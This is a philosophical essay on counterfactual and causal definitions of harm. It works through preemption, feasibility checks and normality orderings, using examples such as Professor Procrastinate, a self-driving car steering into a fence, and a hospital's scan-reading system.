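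In other cases, though, a comparison with everything the agent could have done is more demanding. In one of Hanna's cases, Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Like Clark with his $50 bill, Batman could have made the gift, so only the default keeps us from concluding that he harmed Robin.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that even with a default, the definition is too permissive, because any action the agent could have taken may supply the better outcome. They think that an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. The objection has some force when the default is high and the agent has many options. A doctor who prescribes a good dose of a drug could have prescribed hundreds of slightly different doses, and one of them would probably have suited the patient a little better. If the default is full health, she has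 harmed him by this definition. The harm may be tiny, but a definition under which nearly every prescription does some harm is not much use for a yes-or-no verdict. A knowledge condition would help, since the doctor had no way to know which dose was better.

### Professor Procrastinate

The Joker had to choose among his options at one moment. It is harder to say what someone could have done when the best option takes several steps and she would not have completed them. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter varied in 1986. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she agrees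 and doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. The professor can review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would freely put it off and never do it.

*Actualists* think she ought to decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. *Possibilists* think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could follow. They disagree about whether to hold her future choices fixed when judging what she should do now.

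The example is about duty, but we can also ask about harm. Suppose the professor is the student's supervisor, so the default includes a proper review. Let the first-rate offer be worth 1, the second-rate offer 0.6 and no offer 0, with a default of 1. The professor declines, and the student gets the second-rate offer. For an actualist, the alternative is that she agrees and then does nothing, leaving the student with 0, so declining did no harm. For a possibilist, she could have agreed and written the review, so declining harmed the student by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

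A causal model can represent either view, and the choice of variables and equations determines which, even if the modeller hasn't considered the question. A model might have separate variables for agreeing and reviewing, with an equation under which the professor never reviews. Changing only the first variable from "decline" to "agree" then leaves the student with no offer, which is the actualist's comparison. A model might instead have a single variable for the professor's whole course of action, with "agree and review" as one of its values. Comparing the actual outcome with the outcome under that value shows harm.

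If the professor agrees to review the paper and then fails to do so, actualists can say that agreeing harmed the student by 0.6, because declining would have led to the second-rate offer. Possibilists can say that the harm came from her later failure, which deprived the student of the whole value of the first-rate offer. This difference matters if the professor dies the next day or someone else takes over the review, because then the failure never occurs.

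Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism allows agents to avoid incurring moral obligations. A sufficiently unreliable professor, for example, never has to agree to review anything. Critics of possibilism usually object that following it would make things worse, since a professor who agreed because she *could* write the review, but then didn't, would leave the student with no job. Philosophers have proposed intermediate views, including hybridism and securitism. *Probabilism* offers another solution, designed for people who think that freedom requires an open future.

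In *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025), Thieme observes that the leading accounts of harm are actualist and defends a possibilist account instead. I think he is right about an agent's own free choices. The worry that possibilism gives bad advice matters when the professor is deciding what to do, but a judgment of harm usually comes afterwards and isn't advice. If the student complains that the professor could have reviewed the paper, the professor can reasonably answer that she was too ill to read it, but not that she wouldn't have done it. The encyclopedia entry notes that an agent may also fail to follow through because of ignorance or a lack of dexterity, and in those cases a possibilist has to check whether the agent could have taken the best course.

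### Relevant alternatives

One can still compare an act with what would have happened otherwise but limit which acts are compared. In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme argues that only some acts are relevant alternatives in a given situation. In his example, Arya has a painful disease and must take exactly one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One blue drug, B, would relieve some of her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and the other, C, would leave her even worse off. She does not know this, and she takes B because she likes blue. If she hadn't taken B, she would have taken C, so on the usual comparison B benefited her.

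Thieme thinks this compares the wrong acts. He divides the available outcomes into those close enough to the best to be worth wanting and those that are not. An outcome is close enough if the person's life in it is more like the best available life than the worst. The relevant alternatives are the two broad acts that determine which group the outcome belongs to, here taking the red drug and taking a blue one. On his view, a particular act harms someone if it is a way of doing the worse of the two. Taking B is a way of taking a blue drug, so it harmed Arya.

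He treats the case of Jill the same way. She punches a film star called Jack and ruins his career. If she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead, but she could easily have left him alone. The relevant choice is between attacking him and leaving him alone, so the punch harmed him even though the likely alternative was worse.

This approach doesn't count every slightly imperfect prescription as harmful, because an outcome just short of the best is still close enough to it. But it seems to make the verdict depend too much on the worst thing the agent could have done. The Joker could presumably have killed Batman. If we add Batman's death to the available outcomes, a life that includes one painful eye is far more similar to the life Batman would have had if left alone than to an early death. Spraying the eye then falls on the better side of the division and counts as a benefit. Thieme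 might leave murder out because the Joker wasn't considering it, but then the Joker's intentions would again limit his options. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, adding a worse option never changes the verdict.

Alastair Norcross, whose work Eggleston (2025) criticizes in *Some Acts Really Harm*, would give up the search for a privileged comparison. He holds that an act may lead to a worse world than one alternative and a better world than another, and that there is no further fact about whether it harmed anyone. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman defends always comparing the outcome with how the person would have fared if the agent had left them alone. That works well for both the Joker and Veronica, but it implies that the surgeon who passed over a better technique did no harm, since her patient would have died if she had done nothing. Avoiding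 that result is a good reason to argue about which options belong on the list.

### When the agent has closed off the options

Sometimes an agent lacks an option because of something they did earlier. In an example of Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, but goes to a film at five, knowing that this will make him late. The cinema is 65 minutes from the meeting place, so once he is there, he can no longer keep his promise. If people ought to do only what they can do, then Adams no longer ought to meet Brown at six, which seems to excuse him too easily.

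One reply is to count an action as feasible if it was feasible at *some* time. Brennan and Southwood reject this because of a variant in which Adams slips and breaks his leg as he sets off to meet Brown. Before the fall, he could have got there, but it would be absurd to say that he still ought to go. In the original case, where Adams is sitting in the cinema at a quarter to six, they think it is better to accept that he has no duty to be somewhere he can't reach. Anyone advising him then would scold him and tell him to ring Brown and apologize. He should still feel guilty about what he did earlier, even though he can no longer get to the meeting.

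Each decision should be judged for harm against the options Adams had when he made it. Adams was due to meet Brown at six but went to a film, and Brown waited in the cold for an hour. Going to the film harmed Brown, because Adams could have set off for the meeting instead. Staying in his seat at a quarter to six did not deprive Brown of the meeting, because it was then too late for Adams to get there by six. But if Adams could have rung Brown and did not, his silence also harmed Brown, since a call would have spared him some of the wait. Removing his own options does not prevent Adams from having harmed Brown, because removing them is itself an action with alternatives.

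In an example from Michael Stocker, a man means to clear broken glass from a path where children walk barefoot, but some of the children lasso him and tie him to a tree. Brennan and Southwood think that if a boy then cuts his foot, the man owes nobody a justification or an apology. He couldn't clear the glass because the children had tied him up, not because of any earlier choice of his own.

Whether the harm could have been avoided can depend on how far back one looks. Veronica might have pulled Betty out safely if she had taken a lifesaving course ten years before. If she had considered the course but gone on holiday instead, that choice affected what happened to Betty's arm, and with a high default the definition of Beckers and colleagues counts the holiday as harming Betty. This is a strange result, although it would be less strange if Veronica were the lifeguard and had skipped her training.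 The definition does not distinguish these cases. A lifeguard has a duty to prepare, but that duty bears more on blame than on whether the earlier choice made Betty worse off.

### One scan or every scan

Beckers and colleagues treat the dispute over the missed brain tumour as a dispute about the default, but the family and the hospital also disagree about which decision to assess and what its alternatives were. The family are assessing how one scan was read, while the hospital is assessing its policy for reading all scans.

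The hospital could easily have given this scan to a human reader, but nobody knew that the system would get it wrong. Unless the hospital had some way of picking out the scan in advance, it could have done the right thing only by luck, like the nurse at the cabinet. It could, however, have deliberately chosen a rule for all the scans.

Even so, judging the policy does not remove the harm. Suppose that 1,000 patients have operable tumours, and that they survive if the tumour is found and die otherwise. The system misses 50 tumours, and human readers would miss 80, including 20 that the system also misses. Choosing the system therefore harmed the 30 patients whose tumours only human readers would have found, while choosing human readers would have harmed 60. The system was the better choice, but if this patient was one of the 30, choosing it still harmed her. The hospital can avoid that conclusion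 only by limiting the comparison to outcomes possible under the policy it chose. If every institution could do that, no choice of policy would ever count as harming anyone. A better defence is to admit the harm and argue that the alternative would have harmed more people.

Total expected harm may not show which policy is better. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues discuss a simple case in which each person i has a probability pᵢ of suffering one unit of harm, so the policy's expected harm is p₁ + … + pₙ. This sum is 1 both for a policy that is certain to harm one particular person and for a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of harm, but many people feel differently about the two. Beckers and colleagues therefore suggest applying a weighting function w to each probability, so that the total becomes w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ). The ordinary sum is the special case w(p) = p.

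It would matter, for example, if the system's mistakes fell mainly on patients with a metal implant. The expected number of deaths might be the same, but the risk would be concentrated on a few people, whom the hospital could have identified beforehand. The hospital could then have chosen to send their scans to human readers, so the family of a patient with an implant would have a much stronger case.

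The family might also propose that the system and a person should both have read every scan. With the same figures, this would have found all but 20 of the tumours, including the 30 that the system missed and human readers would have caught. The hospital could not then defend itself by saying that the system is more accurate than people. It would have to argue that it did not have enough staff to read every scan, or that other patients needed them more.

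## Better outcomes that no available action would produce

The verdicts on Veronica, the professor and the hospital all came from changing one decision and working out what would have followed. That method fails in cases of preemption, where a second cause would have produced the same result if the first had not. In a standard example from the philosopher David Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, even though her throw made no difference to whether it broke.

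Harm raises the same problem, because a murderer could claim he didn't harm his victim, since somebody else was about to kill the man anyway. Causal models avoid this result by holding some facts fixed while changing the action. But then the better outcome used to establish harm may be one that no action available to the agent would have produced.

### Keeping some facts as they were

H2 requires that doing x rather than x′ *caused* the outcome o rather than o′. Beckers and colleagues take their definition of causation from the work of the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It has three conditions:

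- **AC1:** The agent did x, and the outcome was o.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W such that, if the agent had done x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value, the outcome would have been o′.
- **AC3:** The cause contains no superfluous part.

AC3 kept Pill A out of the cause of Barney's harm. The set W in AC2 may be empty, in which case AC2 is the ordinary but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes the general idea as but-for causation conditional on some fact that is actually true.

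In the bottle example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw caused it to shatter. The same reasoning does not make Billy's throw a cause. Showing that his throw mattered would require supposing that Suzy's rock missed, but it hit, and AC2 allows variables to be held fixed only at their actual values.

Halpern and Pass admit that fixing facts in this way looks "somewhat ad hoc" at first. They defend it with the example of a loan application. An applicant's gender may affect the decision by affecting her salary, and also by affecting how reliable the lender thinks she is. Someone who wants to know only about the effect through salary can vary the applicant's gender while holding the lender's opinion of her reliability fixed. AC2 does something similar for any cause with several effects, since it can block one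 route to the outcome and leave another open. (It leaves the context alone, so it differs from supposing that the background facts had been otherwise.)

### The heart attack and the cannonball

In Bradley's example of preemption, a heart attack kills Batman a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so by the counterfactual comparison, the heart attack did him no harm.

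Let H be 1 if Batman has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. S is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, K is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and D is 1 if he dies at all. The model that Beckers and colleagues use has these equations:

- S = H
- K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0, and otherwise K = 0
- D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1, and otherwise D = 0

In the actual case, H and C are both 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. Setting H to 0 makes S = 0, but then K becomes 1 and Batman still dies. Setting H to 0 while holding K at its actual value of 0 gives D = 0. The heart attack therefore caused him to be dead rather than alive. If the default is for him to be alive, the heart attack harmed him.

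This verdict seems right, but it depends on a strange situation in which a flaming cannonball hits a living man and does not kill him. Preventing the heart attack would not have brought that about. The problem hardly matters here, because a heart attack has no alternative actions to assess.

It matters more when an agent chose the first cause. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, rebels camped near a group of refugees are about to attack and kill them all. A military drone bombs the refugees' camp, mistaking it for an enemy camp. Beckers and colleagues think that the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died if it had held its fire. AC2 supports this verdict by holding fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill them. If the drone could have bombed the rebels instead, doing so would have saved the refugees without holding any facts fixed. But if it could only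 bomb this one camp or do nothing, no available action would have kept the refugees alive.

The simple comparison still seems to understate the harm when it takes into account when people die. Beckers and colleagues mention that a model of the cannonball case could have a separate variable for whether Batman is alive at each moment. The heart attack then makes a difference, because without it he would have lived slightly longer. But it counts as a very small harm, the loss of a millisecond of life, when he seems to have lost everything because of it. The refugees would similarly have lost only the time between the bombing and the planned attack.

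Philosophers also use "preemption" for cases in which the agent himself would otherwise have done something worse. *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, by Immerman, discusses a man called Knight who chokes a philosopher called Phil. Knight has been learning techniques to manage his anger, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Similarly, the Joker would otherwise have sprayed both of Batman's eyes. Johansson and Risberg report a referee's suggestion that the Joker's case is not really preemption, because it does not involve two potential causes, one of which stops the other from having its effect. The difference matters for a feasibility check because Knight could have left Phil alone, so an available action would have led to a better outcome and no fact has to be held fixed.

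Immerman's comparison with doing nothing gives the right result for Knight. In this simple form, however, it implies that the drone did the refugees no harm, because the rebels would have killed them if the drone had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, raise a different objection, that the account fails when an agent performs several actions at once.

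### The car that hit the fence

Preemption can also make a bad outcome less bad. Beckers and colleagues base their main example on a standard for self-driving cars. Under this standard, a car that meets a difficult situation alerts the driver and allows 10 seconds to take control. If the driver does not react, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops. In the example, Bob's car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway 8 seconds before they would collide. Because this is less than 10 seconds, the manufacturer has limited the software to doing nothing or steering into the safety fence. The car hits the fence, and Bob is hurt, though much less badly than he would have been in the collision.

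C is 1 if there is a stationary car, and F is 1 if Bob's car steers towards the fence. FH is 1 if Bob's car hits the fence, and CH is 1 if it hits the stationary car. O is Bob's utility, which is also the value of his outcome.

- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, and otherwise CH = 0
- O = 1 if FH = 0 and CH = 0
- O = 0.5 if FH = 1
- O = 0 if FH = 0 and CH = 1

In fact C = 1, so the car steers into the fence, CH is 0 and Bob's utility is 0.5. If F is set to 0, the car misses the fence and hits the stationary car, and his utility is 0. But AC2 allows CH to stay at its actual value of 0 when F changes. Bob's car then hits neither the fence nor the stationary car, and his utility is 1. With a default of 1, both H1 and H2 hold, so steering into the fence harmed Bob.

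Neither of the car's two actions could have left Bob unhurt. The outcome worth 1 requires the car to carry on towards an obstacle 8 seconds away yet not hit it. Hitting the fence injured Bob but also saved him from something worse. Holding CH at 0 keeps that protection in the comparison but removes the injury.

This problem can arise for any protective action that has a downside, if the model has a separate variable for the danger the action averted. Veronica's rescue would count as harming Betty even if pulling her by the arm were the only way to save her, because a modeller could remove the rescue while holding fixed that Betty did not drown. The problem also arises for the surgeon who gave the incurable patient some relief, which is why the earlier calculations left out the variable for death from the disease.

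Clause H3 deals with such cases. Let o″ be the outcome that the alternative x′ would have led to with no facts held fixed.

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″). The actual outcome is no better than the one the alternative would really have led to.

An action *strictly harms* the affected person if it satisfies H1, H2 and H3 for the same alternative. Doing nothing would have left Bob at 0, which is less than 0.5, so H3 fails and the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him.

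Harm and strict harm can differ only when the actual outcome lies between the other two, so that u(o″) < u(o) < u(o′). For Bob, these utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1. Beckers and colleagues expect such cases to be quite rare. They may be rare among published examples, but rescues and medical treatments often injure people while saving them from something worse, and all such cases fit this pattern if the model is detailed enough.

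Whenever an action harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. Here, doing nothing would have left Bob at 0 when steering could have left him at 0.5. Beckers and colleagues think that the manufacturer could therefore admit that its policy harmed Bob and argue that the policy was justified. But the admission could be expensive, and a court awarding damages would need to know which outcome to use as o′ in the formula from *Quantifying Harm*, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o). If o′ is the outcome in which Bob is unhurt, the formula gives min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5. If o′ has to be the real result of doing nothing, it gives min(1, 0) − 0.5 = −0.5, which means no harm.

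Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that there is any harm in the case Many Threats, which Beckers and colleagues regard as essentially the same as Bob's. They use it, like Barney's pills, against the two-step, or causal-counterfactual, account of harm. They think Bontly's contrastive version avoids the objection because, on that version, there is no causation of the right kind. Beckers and colleagues reply that there is, because when CH is held at 0, hitting the fence rather than missing it caused Bob to be slightly injured rather than unhurt. They think the car seems to have done Bob no harm because it did him no strict harm.

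This reply preserves the causal definition, but it uses the word "harm" for a comparison that few people would make if they believed the car had only two options. Strict harm is closer to what Bob would have to show in a complaint against the manufacturer.

### Bob's third option

Bob says the car had a third option, which was to alert him. He claims he would then have swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the stationary car and returned to his own lane unhurt. Beckers and colleagues represent this option as F = 2. If Bob is right about his driving, F = 2 leads to O = 1. Steering into the fence rather than alerting him then caused the outcome worth 0.5 rather than the one worth 1. H3 also holds, because 0.5 is less than 1, so the car strictly harmed Bob. This comparison doesn't require holding any fact fixed, and the better outcome passes a feasibility check.

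Bob has to defend both adding a value to F and a new equation on which he reacts within 8 seconds and gets past safely. He needs the equation because the published ones connect the car's steering to the fence and the collision, but do not cover what a driver does after an alert. The 10-second standard does not refute him, because it is the time the car allows drivers, and how long they actually take has to be measured. The manufacturer also cannot defend itself by saying that its software had no option to alert him so late. It chose those options when it designed the car, and Bob can complain about that decision instead.

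Suppose an alert would save one driver in five and the other four would hit the stationary car. The average utility of an alert would be 0.2, so steering into the fence, worth 0.5, would be the better policy. If an alert would have saved Bob, the car still strictly harmed him, just as the hospital's choice of system harmed the patients whose tumours only human readers would have found. O also covers only Bob, and his manoeuvre would have put the people in the oncoming lane at risk.

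### When the alternative is no better and no worse

H3 removes alternatives that would have left the person worse off than they are. Because it uses ≤, an alternative that would have left them equally well off also satisfies it. The cannonball case depends on this, since Batman is dead with or without the heart attack. If H3 used < instead, it would amount to a feasibility check, and neither the heart attack nor the drone would strictly harm anyone.

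Allowing ties creates its own problem, as Johansson and Risberg's case Many Friends shows. Batman has a disease, and a hundred fans are queuing to treat it, but only one will get to give him a pill. The first 99 have pills that would raise him to a moderately high level of well-being. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries and would raise him slightly higher. The first fan gives him her pill. If she had not, the second would have, and so on down the queue. No option open to her would have left Batman better off, and it seems absurd to say that she harmed him.

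Johansson and Risberg use the case against the causal-counterfactual account. The first fan's pill puts Batman at the moderately high level, as would every other pill except the last, the strawberry one. If he had not been at that level, he would presumably have had the strawberry pill and been better off. The account therefore implies that the fan harmed him by curing him. On this account, whether she harmed him depends on what would have happened if he had been in a different state, even though nothing she could do would have put him in the better one.

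The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* compares actions, but AC2 can still make the strawberry pill relevant. Let the moderately high level be 0.7 and the slightly higher one 0.8, and let each fan give Batman a pill only if nobody earlier in the queue has done so. Fans 2 to 99 actually gave him nothing. If the first fan withholds her pill while those facts are held fixed, the last fan reaches him and his utility is 0.8, so H2 holds. H3 also holds, because with nothing held fixed the second fan would have left him at 0.7, his actual level. If the default is his well-being before the disease, and that was 1, the first fan strictly harmed him under this definition.

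A default of 0.7 would avoid this verdict, but the default would have to rise if better pills became available. The bigger problem is the choice of facts. AC2 requires only that *some* set of facts give the better outcome, and the set used here keeps 98 fans standing still while the last one walks forward. Holding the other 99 still would have left Batman untreated and shown how much the first fan helped him. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so someone looking for harm has many chances to find it. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether there was harm is intractable in general, but they expect the models that policymakers use to be small.

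The definition given by Beckers and colleagues does better with two other cases that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg use against causal accounts. In one, the Joker sprays one of Batman's eyes with the last of his tear gas. The Riddler is tempted to spray the other eye but decides that one is enough. If the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone. But if Batman had not ended up with *exactly one* sprayed eye, it would most likely have been because the Riddler sprayed the other. On an account that evaluates the state of having exactly one sprayed eye, Batman is therefore better off in that state, and the Joker did no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead compare the Joker's spraying with his not spraying, which would have left both eyes clear.

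The other case concerns contrastive accounts. Suppose the superb set of golf clubs in More Golf has two clubs and the very good set has only one. Giving Robin the very good set rather than nothing causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number. Johansson and Risberg count this as a problem because Robin would be better off with an even number of clubs if that number were two. But the alternative here would have given him none. Beckers and colleagues assign utilities to complete outcomes, so owning no clubs has its own value, separate from the value of owning two.

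### The parent and the two children

Beckers and colleagues use a harder case to show how their definition differs from the counterfactual comparison. A person, here called the parent, must choose which of two children will live. Beckers and colleagues compare this to *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother is forced to make such a choice. X is 1 if the parent chooses the first child and 2 if the parent chooses the second. L₁ is 1 if the first child lives and 0 if that child dies, and L₂ is defined the same way for the second child.

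- L₁ = 1 if X = 1, and otherwise L₁ = 0
- L₂ = 1 if X = 2, and otherwise L₂ = 0

Let the parent's utility be 1 if both children live, 0.5 if only one lives and 0 if neither does, with a default utility of 1. The parent chooses the first child and gets a utility of 0.5. Choosing the second would also have given 0.5, so the parent is not harmed according to the counterfactual comparison.

AC2 allows L₁ to stay at its actual value of 1 while X changes to 2. The first child then lives because L₁ is held fixed, and the second lives because the parent chose them. Both children survive, which neither choice could have achieved in reality, and the parent's utility is 1. H1 and H2 therefore hold, and H3 holds because the two real options are tied. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the choice strictly harmed the parent. Choosing the second child would also have strictly harmed the parent, by the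 same argument with L₂ held at 1.

### Should a feasibility check overturn the verdict?

A feasibility check would overturn the verdict of strict harm, and there are good reasons to overturn it. The parent would do strict harm whichever option they chose, so the verdict gives no reason to choose one over the other. The shortfall test had the same problem, since under it the surgeon harmed the patient whether or not he operated.

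Overturning the verdict would still leave two other findings of harm. If somebody forced the parent to choose, both children would have lived without that threat, so the threat harmed the parent by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The choice also harmed the second child, even if the parent was blameless, because in a model that uses this child's utility, the value is 0 under the actual choice and 1 under the other. Both findings pass a feasibility check for the event or decision they concern.

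The verdict also seems to conflict with the rule against changing one part of an outcome while keeping another. Beckers and colleagues describe the parent's outcomes by which children live, which suggests that the first child's survival is part of the outcome. If so, their rule should forbid holding L₁ at 1. The two choices would then lead to outcomes of equal utility, H2 would fail, and the choice would not have harmed the parent. They could answer that the children's survival causes the parent's outcome but is not part of it. But a patient could say the same about the relief and the pain of an operation, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

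Another of their examples leads to an odd verdict. An officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot a man. One soldier obeys orders, but the other is a spy who does the opposite of what he is told. The officer gives no order, and the spy shoots the man dead. If the officer had given the order, the spy would not have shot. If we also hold fixed the fact that the loyal soldier did not shoot, the man would have survived. With a default of being alive, the officer therefore strictly harmed the man by *not* ordering his death. Beckers and colleagues accept that the officer is much less plausibly a cause of the death when he gives no order than when he gives one. They set this aside as a problem for theories of causation in general, where a common remedy is to bring in norms.

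The best reason to keep the verdict that the parent caused harm is that a feasibility check that overturned it would also imply that the drone did not harm the refugees. Holding its fire would not have saved the refugees, just as choosing the other child would not have saved both. If the drone nevertheless harmed the refugees, a better outcome that no available action would produce can be enough to show harm. Beckers and colleagues also treat harm as morally neutral, so we can say that the parent's choice harmed a child without blaming the parent.

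Someone could also support the verdict by pointing out that both children were alive before the choice. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with a historical baseline, which makes the comparison with the past instead of with what would have happened otherwise. On such a view, it would not matter that no available choice could have kept both children alive. But this kind of view has trouble accounting for the harm to the boy whose mother stopped his recovery, since he ended up no worse off than before.

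The cases differ in what remains if the check rules out harm by the action or event in question. In the table below, the default is 1 in every case, and the last column lists any other danger whose absence alone would have prevented the loss.

| Action or event | Actual utility | Utility under the alternative | Utility with some facts held fixed | Other danger that made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
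| The heart attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| The drone's bombing | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Steering into the fence | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | The stationary car |
| The first fan's pill | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | The disease |
| The parent's choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The threat |

A feasibility check tests whether the alternative would have been better than what actually happened, and in all five cases it would not have been. Clearing the car, the fan and the parent of harm is acceptable, because a simple comparison still identifies what harmed Bob, Batman and the parent. Clearing the drone is unacceptable, because the refugees would all be dead without any single event having harmed them. The rebels killed nobody, and without their plan the drone would still have bombed the camp. It seems reasonable to let the check overturn a finding of harm when something else accounts for the loss, but not when the only other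 candidate is a threat that never took effect.

The officer's case shows that this rule is still too simple. Whichever decision he makes, one soldier's shot accounts for the death, because the man would have lived if that soldier had not fired. The rule therefore correctly clears the officer if he gives no order, but it also wrongly clears him if he gives the order and the loyal soldier obeys.

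## Which variations in the situation are reasonable

Neither of the officer's decisions would have saved the victim, because one soldier was loyal and the other was a spy. Had both soldiers been loyal, the order would have killed the man and silence would have saved him. In that situation the officer plainly harms him by giving the order but not by staying silent, and most people would judge the actual case in the same way. This gives some reason to let a feasibility check change the background facts as well as the action.

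But one can change the background in any direction. If both soldiers had been spies, the order would have saved the man, and the officer's silence would look like the fatal choice. Anyone who assumes two loyal soldiers needs a reason not to assume two spies. A check's *allowed variations* are the changes in the background that it permits, and the verdict can depend on them as much as on what the agent did.

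### The check as a formula

Let c be the actual context, V the set of contexts that the check permits, and A the set of actions available to the agent. U(x′, c′) is the utility the affected person would have if the agent did x′ in context c′. The default d then counts against what the agent did if

U(x′, c′) ≥ d for some x′ in A and some c′ in V.

This formula is a reconstruction. Beckers and colleagues observe that the default is "not always achievable", but their definition includes no condition for when it is.

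If V contains only the actual context, the formula amounts to the restoration test, which is too strict as a general test for harm. A test for harm of any size replaces d with the actual utility and requires the alternative's utility to exceed it.

The check is strictest when c is the only context in V, but even then the agent has some alternatives. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe a forest fire whose context includes the psychological conditions that determine whether an arsonist drops her match. An intervention on the match overrides those conditions, so even the strictest check does not excuse an arsonist who says her state of mind made dropping it inevitable. It does excuse the drone, because the refugees die in the actual context whether or not it fires.

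If V contains every context that the variables can describe, the check excludes almost no defaults, only those that no combination of action and background could produce. The patient never fell ill in some contexts in V, so full health passes as a default, and a surgeon who operated perfectly is still judged against it.

Between these extremes, adding a context to V can make a failed check pass but never the reverse, so the parties have the same reasons to argue over variations as over options.

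The word "some" can also make the formula too permissive. Suppose V includes contexts in which the medicine cabinet has a different three-digit code. The nurse entered 471, which is the right code in one context out of a thousand, so the formula implausibly implies that she could have opened the cabinet. When V is large, it makes more sense to ask whether the alternative would have worked in a good share of the contexts, which amounts to the requirement of a reasonable chance of success.

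### Lewis on "can"

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of why people disagree about what someone could have done. In a 1976 essay on time travel, he proposed that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that the conversation determines which facts those are. For example, he said that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, because he had the right larynx and nervous system. It was also true that he couldn't speak Finnish, and so couldn't work as an interpreter in Helsinki, because he had never learned it. The second claim takes more facts into account.

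Lewis's analysis fits the formula directly, with V containing every context in which all the facts we hold fixed are true. V shrinks as we hold more facts fixed, from all contexts when we fix none to only the actual context when we fix them all. For example, the patient could have ended up in full health if we hold fixed only the surgeon's skill and equipment, but not if we also hold fixed her disease. Two lawyers who make these different claims have not yet contradicted each other, because they hold different facts fixed.

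Lewis used the analysis to answer a puzzle about a man who travels back in time to kill his grandfather. The man can do it given his rifle, his training and the clear view, but not given that his grandfather lived for decades afterwards. We don't normally consider that last fact when we ask what a marksman can do. Someone defending an act against a charge of harm can make the same mistake by including the harm among the facts held fixed. If the facts about Betty's rescue include her broken arm, it follows trivially that Veronica could not have avoided breaking it.

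So the outcome itself must not be one of the facts held fixed. Lewis lets the conversation determine which other facts are held fixed, which works well enough when two people want to understand each other. It helps less in a dispute over harm, where each side has a reason to want different facts fixed.

### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock offer a more definite approach, adding to a causal model a *normality ordering* that ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. A world here is a complete list of values for the model's variables. The ordering is a partial preorder, meaning that every world is at least as normal as itself, that if one world is at least as normal as a second and the second is at least as normal as a third, then the first is at least as normal as the third, and that some pairs of worlds may have no ranking. In *Cause, Responsibility, and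 Blame*, Halpern (2014) uses this ordering to dismiss some contingencies as unreasonable or too far-fetched.

The ordering of worlds by how typical they are was introduced because cases with the same equations can call for different verdicts. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to start a fire. If L, M and FF stand for the lightning, the match and the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, M), and both the lightning and the match count as causes. Now suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Let A be 1 if the assassin holds back, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The equation VS = max(A, B) has the same form, yet hardly anyone thinks the antidote caused the victim to survive. The antidote would have made a difference only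 if the assassin had used the poison, and that world ranks low because people typically don't poison coffee.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens (the statistical sense) or what conforms to a rule (the prescriptive sense). The rule may be a moral rule, a law, an institution's policy, or the way a heart or a car engine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people shift easily between the two senses, and they admit that this can do damage. For example, schools used to force left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if being in the minority were a fault.

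An experiment by Knobe and Fraser separates the two senses of "normal", and Halpern uses it in his lecture slides *Actual Causality* to illustrate the ordering. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One day an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Most people say that Smith caused the problem. The rule explains this judgment, since a world in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal, in the prescriptive sense, than one in which only Smith does. Frequency can't explain it, because professors take pens too. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore treat causation as a matter of degree. To compare two causes, they take the most normal world that shows each one's effect,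 and the cause whose world is more normal is the better cause.

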